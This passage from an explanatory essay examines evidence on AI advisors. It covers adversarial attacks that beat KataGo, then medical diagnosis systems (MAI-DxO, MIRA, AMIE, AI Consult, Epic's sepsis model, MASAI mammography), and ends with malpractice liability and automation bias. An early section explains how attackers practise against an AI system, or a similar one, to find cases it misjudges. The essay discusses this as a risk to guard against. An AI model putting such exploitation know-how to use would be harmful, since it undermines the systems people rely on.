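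It was still a considerable achievement. 观察者网 cites a Korean newspaper's view that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and reports that experts would have considered even one win a success. But three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin had a 30% chance of winning each game, he would still win the match about 22% of the time. KataGo might also have done better with more time per move.

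PC Gamer also called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had done so years earlier with the ring attack. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official match with a two-stone handicap. Shin's results are evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength because he tried to protect a lead by playing sound Go, whereas Pelrine set out to reach positions that KataGo misjudges.

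An AI's strong reputation can make its mistakes harder to notice. 羊城晚报 reports that when an AI leaves a weak group undefended, its opponents tend to assume it has already worked out a reply. They are usually right, but KataGo also leaves its stones undefended when it falls for the ring attack, and a player who trusted its judgement might not try to capture them.

### When an opponent can study the advisor

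Many AI advisors outside games also face opponents who want them to fail. Criminals can test a bank's fraud detector with small payments until they learn which ones it lets through, and an enemy in war has even stronger reasons to look for errors. The opponent then partly controls the distribution shift, and will prefer the cases that the advisor handles worst.

Keeping the system secret offers some protection, but an attacker may be able to practise on a similar one. Wang and colleagues' program had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine, who understood the attack and could adapt it, also beat Leela Zero. A buyer should ask whether skilled attackers have had time to practise against the system, and whether they have done so since its last update.

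Human experts have exploitable habits too. Professionals gave up long-established openings within a few years of seeing an AI's evaluations, and Choi and colleagues concluded in 2021 that even the best players have biases. The comparison with KataGo is also unfair in one respect, because nobody can practise in secret against an unchanging copy of a human champion. An opponent who could might find tricks that worked just as well against the human.

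An attacker can do this to a program, though, and not to a person. People can also change their play after one strange defeat, while a fixed program repeats its mistake until someone retrains it. Tseng and colleagues note that novices can easily learn to defend against the ring attack, which KataGo still struggled with after extensive training. A weakness in a widely used program also affects all its users. An institution that replaces its experts with an AI may therefore make fewer mistakes in ordinary cases but become easier for a determined opponent to defeat.

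Keeping people involved can help if they know what to look for, as the winners of the freestyle chess tournaments did. A Go player who has learned to recognise the ring may have good reason to overrule KataGo, even though it is much stronger overall. A bank could teach its staff the tricks that have fooled its fraud detector and let them override it when they see one, but this wouldn't protect the bank from a trick that only the criminals had found.

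## Diagnosis: results on simulated cases and results with patients

Patients rarely try to make a diagnostic program fail, so medicine mostly avoids the problem KataGo had with hostile opponents. The difficulty in medicine is that a test like Microsoft's replaces the patient with a written file. Researchers have also tested AI systems on the records of ordinary patients, with doctors and members of the public as users, and in working clinics. In these tests, an AI's lead over people often shrinks or disappears, although some trials in clinics have found benefits.

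### How Microsoft's simulated consultation works

Microsoft's system is called MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Earlier tests usually gave a language model a complete case summary and asked for a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Science* paper, describes a benchmark called SDBench. It turns the 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into text conversations in which contestants must gather the information themselves.

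The contestant, human or AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whom antibiotics haven't helped. The contestant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. Three programs run the rest of the simulation:

- The *gatekeeper* is a language model with access to the full case file. It releases a finding only when the contestant asks for it specifically, and it refuses vague requests.
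- The *cost estimator* matches each test to a US billing code and a price from a large health system's 2023 list. It adds $300 for each visit, which can include several questions.
- The *judge* is another language model, which compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A diagnosis scoring four or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

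When a contestant orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In a pilot, it answered "not available", but this revealed that the contestant was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. Still, a contestant who follows an unusual line of reasoning is relying partly on invented results.

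The judge seems reliable. Microsoft's doctors independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with it on five. They thought it had marked four of those too strictly.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five members of a medical panel. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks the tests that would best tell them apart, and one argues against the leading theory. A fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

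### Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model

The 2025 version compared these systems with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines, chatbots and other online sources, partly because the journal's answers are online.

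| Contestant (2025 version) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' figures cover only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so this difference doesn't explain their lead. Their better results on those cases also make *leakage*, the presence of test answers in a model's training data, an unlikely explanation, since the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

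Without a budget limit, the panel raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, but cut its testing costs by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that the underlying models also account for much of the improvement in the *Science* version, where the best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A hospital that already has a strong general model might therefore gain mainly lower testing costs from MAI-DxO, and could lose a good deal of accuracy if its supplier switched to a weaker model.

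The *Science* version also answers one objection to the first comparison by including doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet. These resources helped, but the doctors still got 36% right, less than half of MAI-DxO's score. They also worked alone. Nori and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master such a wide range of cases, and asked whether AI should be compared with whole hospital teams instead, a comparison nobody has yet made on SDBench.

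The doctors also averaged less than 12 minutes per case in the 2025 version, and those who ordered more tests tended to be more accurate. More time or effort might have narrowed the gap, although the best of them got only 41% right.

The *Science* researchers also tested the system on US emergency admissions. 박 reports that the system diagnosed 80% of them correctly and doctors diagnosed 47%. The doctors did much better on these patients than on the journal's cases, while the system did about equally well on both. The journal's cases may therefore exaggerate how much worse doctors do than the system in ordinary hospital work.

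### What the simulation leaves out

SDBench leaves out several things that doctors deal with every day:

- Healthy patients. Everyone in the benchmark has something wrong with them, so a contestant never has to recognise that a patient is well.
- Common illness. A few of the cases involve common diseases, but the journal chose them all for being difficult and instructive. A clinic sees far more colds and strained backs.
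- History-taking. The gatekeeper answers in precise medical language. A real patient may forget something, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer it.
- Physical examination. The contestant reads what another doctor has already found. In a clinic, somebody has to notice the swelling first.
- Follow-up. The case ends with the diagnosis. A real doctor can treat the most likely cause, see the patient again in a week and change course.

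Nori and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that they couldn't measure false positives and don't know whether the system's gains extend to everyday conditions. Their cost estimates exclude the risk, discomfort and delay that tests can cause, and they call both these estimates and the doctors' scores first-order approximations. They conclude that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the system.

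For a general practice, the most serious gap in SDBench is probably its lack of healthy patients. A system that looked for a rare disease in everyone would only run up higher costs on the benchmark. In a clinic, it would send healthy people for scans and biopsies, some of which would harm them. A benchmark could include healthy people fairly easily, but it would need a way to weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer.

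### Testing on the records of real patients

Using the records of ordinary patients solves part of the problem. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 people who had come to a Boston emergency department. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. That lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's on the journal cases, although the models, doctors and scoring were different.

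Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) calls this a real-world test, but adds that the model worked from text alone. Doctors also use images, sounds and the way a patient behaves. The emergency staff wrote the notes, so they had already decided which of these observations to record. A model that does well with good notes could do much worse in a hospital where the notes are poor.

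In June 2026 *Nature* published a test of MIRA, an AI agent that can question patients, order tests and plan treatment. 科学网's *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (2026) reports that MIRA worked through more than 500 real emergency cases by talking to another AI that played the patient. It diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* describes a group of six. Four were trainees, one of whom had only just passed the German licensing exam, and the other two were a radiologist and a specialist in blood diseases and cancer. The researchers also recruited four fully qualified doctors with 7 to 11 years of practice. A ten-point lead over the group of six is therefore weak evidence that MIRA would beat a senior emergency physician.

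That study counted an answer as correct if it matched the main diagnosis in the hospital's records. These records are closer to ordinary practice than a journal's carefully chosen cases, but hospitals sometimes record the wrong diagnosis, and an AI that gave the right one would then be marked wrong.

A model can also reach the right answer in a way that would be unsafe in practice. According to M3 Global Research's summary of a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were still possible. The researchers concluded that the models weren't ready to make clinical decisions alone. Brodeur's team likewise wanted clinical trials before hospitals relied on its results, and epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models only for second opinions until then.

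### When doctors use the model

Few hospitals plan to let an AI diagnose patients alone, so it is more useful to ask whether doctors diagnose better with its help. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports one of the first randomised trials of this. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half had only their usual references, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

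The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. It was better at the task than the doctors were, but using it barely raised their scores.

Some doctors may have had too little practice with chatbots. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while many of the doctors probably used it like a search engine. Others may have trusted their own first impression over the model's. The trial couldn't separate these explanations. Training should help doctors who lack practice, but doctors who write good prompts can still ignore the answers.

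Later trials found larger gains. In 2025 Goh's group gave 92 doctors cases and asked how they would manage the patient's condition, such as which treatment to start. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how doctors and the AI worked together. The doctor and the AI each gave an independent diagnosis, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. In a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with ordinary references scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly better than either group that worked with the AI.

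The 2024 result may therefore not be permanent. Doctors can gain much of a good model's advantage if the software makes their disagreements with the model hard to overlook. But none of these trials showed that adding a doctor improved on the model's own diagnoses, at least on written cases.

Trials like these also need a control group. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* used a different design, in which 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases and then reconsidered them the same day with a model's suggestions. The doctors might have corrected some mistakes on a second look anyway, so this design can't show how much of any improvement came from the model.

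Even a tool that doctors like may help in a different way than its buyers expected. In a 2026 trial, certified diagnostic software saved time but didn't raise accuracy. The time saved could be valuable in a crowded clinic, but a hospital that bought the software to prevent misdiagnosis would be disappointed.

An older kind of software was also disappointing in a trial with real patients. Hautz and colleagues (2025) studied 1,204 people who came to four Swiss emergency departments with problems such as fever, fainting or abdominal pain. The departments took turns using a program that lists possible diagnoses. Signs of a possible missed diagnosis, such as a return visit, a changed diagnosis or a death within two weeks, appeared in 18% of patients whether or not the doctors had used the program.

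That program came before modern language models, so the result is weak evidence of how MAI-DxO would do. It does illustrate how hard it is to improve outcomes in an emergency department by suggesting diagnoses. Many patients there have an obvious problem, and others need observation more than a longer list of possible diagnoses.

### When members of the public use it

People without medical training may gain even less from a model that does well alone. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

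When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

People often left out details the models needed, and the models gave inconsistent advice. Two users described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people didn't always include it in their final answer.

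Bean's team also replaced the human participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their results were a poor predictor of how real people would do with a given model. The same concern applies to Microsoft's gatekeeper and MIRA's artificial patient, because a program that always gives a full answer to the question asked removes much of the difficulty of a consultation.

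The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People might also describe their own symptoms more carefully than those of an imaginary patient. But a higher score on medical questions wouldn't show that either problem had gone away, because the models in this trial already scored well on such questions.

More structured tools may do better. Symptom checkers usually lead the user through a series of questions, so patients don't have to work out what to mention. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which Cotte and colleagues compared what patients intended to do before using an AI symptom checker with what they did afterwards. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This before-and-after comparison of the same patients is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

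### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool that clinicians don't have to prompt. Its AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads what clinicians enter into the patient's electronic record during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may want to read, and red for a possible safety problem. Only a red light interrupts the visit, and the clinician still makes every decision.

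Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi. They randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers estimated that using it across Penda would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic errors a year.

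In the early weeks, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and the tool's benefit became clear only after Penda had coached its staff and followed up on how they used it. A clinic that bought the software without that effort might not get the same results.

The reviewers judged the care from written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to record more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than in what happened to patients. Among patients whom Penda later contacted, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people with minor illnesses recover whatever their clinician does, so a study needs very many patients to detect an effect on recovery. Penda and the health organisation PATH planned a further randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes directly. An independent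 result would be especially useful because staff from OpenAI and Penda took part in the first study.

AI Consult probably works better than the chatbots in Bean's trial because a trained clinician questions and examines the patient before the AI receives any information. Clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, provide much of Penda's care. The tool might benefit experienced specialists less because they would make fewer mistakes for it to catch.

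### AMIE: from actors to patients

Google has moved its medical chatbot, AMIE, closer to conducting consultations itself. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Tu and colleagues had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and consult either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors by text. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26, including empathy. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text, so the format favoured the chatbot.

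Most care takes more than one visit. A second study, published in *Nature* in June 2026, compared AMIE with 21 general practitioners on 100 scenarios covering several visits. 科学网 reports that AMIE matched the doctors at reasoning about disease management, and beat them on the precision of its treatments and on how closely it followed clinical guidelines. AMIE checks its answers against these guidelines, and the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect them, so the test measured something AMIE does especially well. But a patient with three diseases and strong views about side effects may need a doctor to depart from the guidelines.

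In 2026 researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested AMIE with real patients. A hundred adults chatted with it before a primary-care appointment, and their doctors could read the conversation. A human supervisor watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%.

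Independent reviewers rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors' overall, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Written cases rarely test those qualities, since whoever answers one is free to choose a treatment that the patient can't afford. The study had no comparison group of patients without AMIE, and a hundred conversations are far too few to detect rare dangers. By the rule of three, even if none of 100 conversations had a serious problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

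Microsoft has taken a similar step with the same hospital to study MAI-DxO in its emergency department and on its wards. 박 reports that this work has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. Until the study produces results, all the evidence for MAI-DxO comes from cases that had already ended.

### A sepsis alarm that hospitals adopted before testing it

Two older systems show how much difference this kind of testing can make. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built the first to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. It regularly calculates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the risk rises. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy.

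*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tests Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It reports the *area under the curve*, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

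At a typical setting, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alarm for 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alarms were for patients who had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the disease. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were people whom the alarm caught and doctors had failed to treat promptly.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Tuning changes the score at which an alarm goes off, so a hospital can have fewer false alarms or fewer missed cases. It doesn't change the area under the curve, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

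Some of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Its definition relied partly on billing codes and on when doctors had started treatment, while the Michigan team used standard clinical criteria. The model also used information about doctors' orders, including prescriptions, so its predictions could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that its predictions were close to guesswork when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, which is when staff most needed a warning.

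A test on old records can easily miss this problem, because it counts a correct prediction as a success even if the doctor had already recognized the illness. A trial would have compared patients' outcomes with and without the alarm. Epic later changed the model so that hospitals could train it on their own patients' data. That should help with differences between hospitals, but it doesn't by itself show that patients benefit.

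### A screening system that passed a randomised trial

The second system reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen women for breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each set. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

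| MASAI result | With AI | Usual screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported the first two results, along with 44% fewer readings for radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the other two in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

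A higher detection rate isn't enough to show that screening has improved. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and finding them would lead to unnecessary treatment. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test because they include the ones that screening missed. The trial showed that AI support was no worse on this measure. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

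The sepsis model and the mammogram system both gave patients a risk score, but researchers had much better evidence for the second:

- Swedish researchers tested the system inside the screening programme that would use it, on the same mix of mostly healthy women. Hospitals adopted Epic's model largely on the developer's own figures.
- They compared two complete ways of working, including the radiologists. Epic's figures described only how well its model ranked patients.
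- They followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. The sepsis model's target partly reflected what doctors had already noticed.

Mammography was also an easier place to start. Clinics take the images in a standard way, and radiologists have time to look at them again, whereas a sepsis alarm interrupts staff who are busy with several patients. MASAI tested one AI product with experienced radiologists at a few sites in south-western Sweden, and it wasn't designed to measure deaths from breast cancer. A country where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would save less work and would need to check the other results for itself.

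### What it costs to wait

Long trials can also lead to deaths by delaying useful tools. Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 795,000 Americans die or are permanently disabled each year after a misdiagnosis. The figure is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from error rates for a limited number of diseases, but even if the true number is much smaller, an effective tool could prevent a great deal of harm. Dominic King of Microsoft AI said in an interview that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the supply of medical expertise and the demand for it (quoted in Сизов). A warning that the AI might be worse than a doctor doesn't help people who can't see one.

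How long to wait depends on how likely the tool is to work. Suppose a region thinks there is a 60% chance that a new system would prevent 200 serious injuries a year, and a 40% chance that it would cause 100. Using it everywhere would prevent 80 injuries a year on average (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100), or 400 over five years, assuming nobody would notice if it was doing harm.

If the region instead gives the system to a random half of its patients for a year, it prevents an average of 40 injuries. If it then knows whether the system works, and uses it everywhere only if it does, it will prevent an average of 120 injuries in each of the next four years (0.6 × 200). The total is 520, so the one-year trial is better than immediate adoption. A three-year trial would prevent only 360, which is worse than immediate adoption. A trial of two and a half years would prevent the same number as immediate adoption.

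These numbers are invented, but they show why supporters of early adoption and supporters of trials can both be right. A slow trial of a promising system can do more harm than good, especially if a better version replaces it before the results arrive. A quick trial can be worth running even when the system will probably work. It also gives many patients access straight away, so adopting the system and waiting aren't the only options.

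Two recent studies suggest that such trials are practical. MASAI finished enrolling women in less than two years, and its early safety results appeared in 2023, well before the trial ended. Penda collected data on nearly 40,000 visits within months because it built the comparison into its normal work. Both tools had a limited role, and clinicians made the final decisions, which reduced the danger to patients.

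The current evidence supports adopting some uses of AI more urgently than others. AI-supported breast screening has succeeded in a large trial, and health services with similar programmes have good reason to adopt it now. AI Consult has reduced errors in the clinics that use it, which is a strong argument for a wider randomised rollout even though its full effect on patients' health isn't yet known. The only evidence for letting MAI-DxO diagnose patients alone comes from written cases, none of which involved a healthy person.

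The argument is strongest where people have no doctor, since an AI could be worse than a doctor and still much better than nothing. Nori and colleagues hope that systems like theirs will help in such places. But people in Bean's trial who used chatbots did no better than those who used their ordinary sources of information, so developers can't assume that even this lower standard is easy to meet. They could test this by comparing chatbots with people's ordinary sources of information in places without doctors.

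## Doctors who disagree with the AI: error, blame and skill

When a hospital installs a diagnostic tool, doctors who disagree with it can become easier to blame for their mistakes. Before the hospital has the software, if a radiologist misses a bleed on a brain scan, reviewers ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. Afterwards, the records may show that the software flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the warning, which makes it easy for a lawyer to argue that the bleed was visible. If the software missed it too, the radiologist can at least point to that in their defense.

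### How malpractice law could favour the machine

In American law, doctors commit malpractice if they harm a patient by giving worse care than a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have given. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that this standard of care could eventually push doctors out of diagnosis altogether. They expect the standard to include using a machine once machines have demonstrably better success rates. At first, a doctor and a machine may do better together than either alone, because they make different mistakes. But as the machine improves, the doctor's corrections will help less often, and the pressure to leave diagnosis to the machine could become overwhelming.

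The job market could make this hard to reverse. Froomkin and colleagues expect radiologists' salaries to fall first, which would slow their replacement by making them cheaper to employ. But medical students who care about pay would then choose other specialties, and demand for radiologists could eventually shrink to almost nothing, leaving few people who could check the machine's work. Froomkin and colleagues therefore want to change the standard of care to require doctors to take a meaningful part in diagnosis.

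Courts sometimes find doctors negligent even when they follow standard practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young. But such rulings are rare, and some lawyers think current law encourages doctors to stick to standard practice. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises their argument that doctors who follow standard practice are generally safe from liability, so the safest way to use an AI is to confirm what they were going to do anyway. A doctor who gets an unusual but better recommendation then has a reason to ignore it. These two accounts may describe different periods, since standard practice protects a doctor who ignores the AI only until using the AI becomes standard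 practice.

Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have a duty to rely on an AI only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge when its advice suits the patient. On this view, a score like MAI-DxO's on written cases wouldn't create a duty by itself.

A commentator at Equitable Growth doubted that machines could replace doctors, because doctors are the ones who decide afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. This argument holds for a cancer that a biopsy can confirm, but it is weaker for conditions that no later test settles, where the diagnosis in the patient's file might just be the machine's.

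Nobody knows which of these predictions will hold up in court. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says the courts haven't worked out liability for medical AI, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The best evidence so far comes from experiments with mock jurors.

### What mock jurors decide

In a study in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story, and only the AI's role changed.

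| What participants read | Held the radiologist liable: brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody used AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, with its rate of false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Disagreeing with an AI that was right made things considerably worse for the radiologist. Bernstein concludes in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who misses something the AI found may be worse off than one who had no AI.

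Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms eliminated the penalty in the brain bleed case, but had a small and uncertain effect in the cancer case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that people judged less harshly when given error rates. A hospital that wants its doctors to feel free to disagree with an AI tool therefore has a reason to record the tool's false alarms and be ready to present the figures in court.

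Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up, the same group gave nearly 300 mock jurors another case of a missed brain bleed, this one causing irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the result. But reading every scan twice takes longer, and many hospitals bought the software to save time. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such findings can help hospitals choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. AJMC (2026) cautions that the findings can't predict the outcomes of real trials.

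Treatment decisions follow a slightly different pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. But rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame (Health Imaging, *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*). This is evidence against the claim that the law makes it safest to ignore unusual advice. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer still advises doctors not to follow the AI if they strongly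 believe it is wrong.

All these participants read short written accounts, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But doctors and the insurers who settle claims act on what they expect a jury to think.

### When following the AI is safer for the doctor than for the patient

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one of them is right. Being wrong after following the AI costs the doctor one unit of blame, and being wrong after overruling it costs four. If p is the chance that the AI is right when they disagree, the doctor's expected costs are:

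Following: (1 − p) × 1

Overruling: p × 4

The doctor can expect less blame for following the AI whenever 1 − p is less than 4p, or p is above 20%. If both mistakes harm the patient equally, following is better for the patient only when p is above 50%. When p is between 20% and 50%, a doctor who wants to avoid blame will follow an AI that is more likely to be wrong than right.

If the AI is right in 30 of 100 disagreements, a doctor who always follows it will be wrong 70 times and receive 70 units of blame. A doctor who always overrules it will be wrong only 30 times but receive 120 units, because each error made by overruling the AI brings four times as much blame. The doctor who always follows the AI is therefore blamed less, even though 40 more patients get the wrong answer.

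In general, if wrongly overruling the AI is k times as bad for the doctor as wrongly following it, the doctor does best to follow it when p is above 1/(1 + k). The mock-juror results suggest that k is smaller than four. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had disagreed and 50.0% when it had made the same mistake, so k is about 1.5 and the threshold is about 41%. In the lung cancer case, the threshold is about 45%. These figures cover only the risk of losing a lawsuit, and a doctor may worry more about a manager's reaction or a complaint to the licensing board.

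But the two possible mistakes seldom harm the patient equally. When an AI flags a bleed that a radiologist can't see, wrongly overruling it could leave the patient with brain damage, while wrongly following it may only lead to another scan. If the missed bleed is four times as harmful, the patient's threshold is also 20%, and fear of blame pushes the radiologist towards the right decision. The danger is greater when the AI clears a scan on which the radiologist sees something worrying. With the same harms, following the AI is right for the patient only if p is above 80%. Few patients sue over an extra scan, so radiologists have little legal reason to suppress that kind of doubt, but a hospital that judges them on how many scans they order might give them one.

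### Right and wrong advice, by experience

The AI's answer often shapes the opinion that the threshold assumes doctors have already formed on their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

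| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a hospital tested its staff only with correct suggestions, all three groups would seem about equally good. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Only five of the participants were very experienced. The opening run of ten correct suggestions may also have made everyone more trusting, as a good record did for the students who argued with Jones and colleagues' chatbots.

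In a *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) also measured doctors' unaided accuracy. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a normal AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the biased model had relied on did little to limit the harm.

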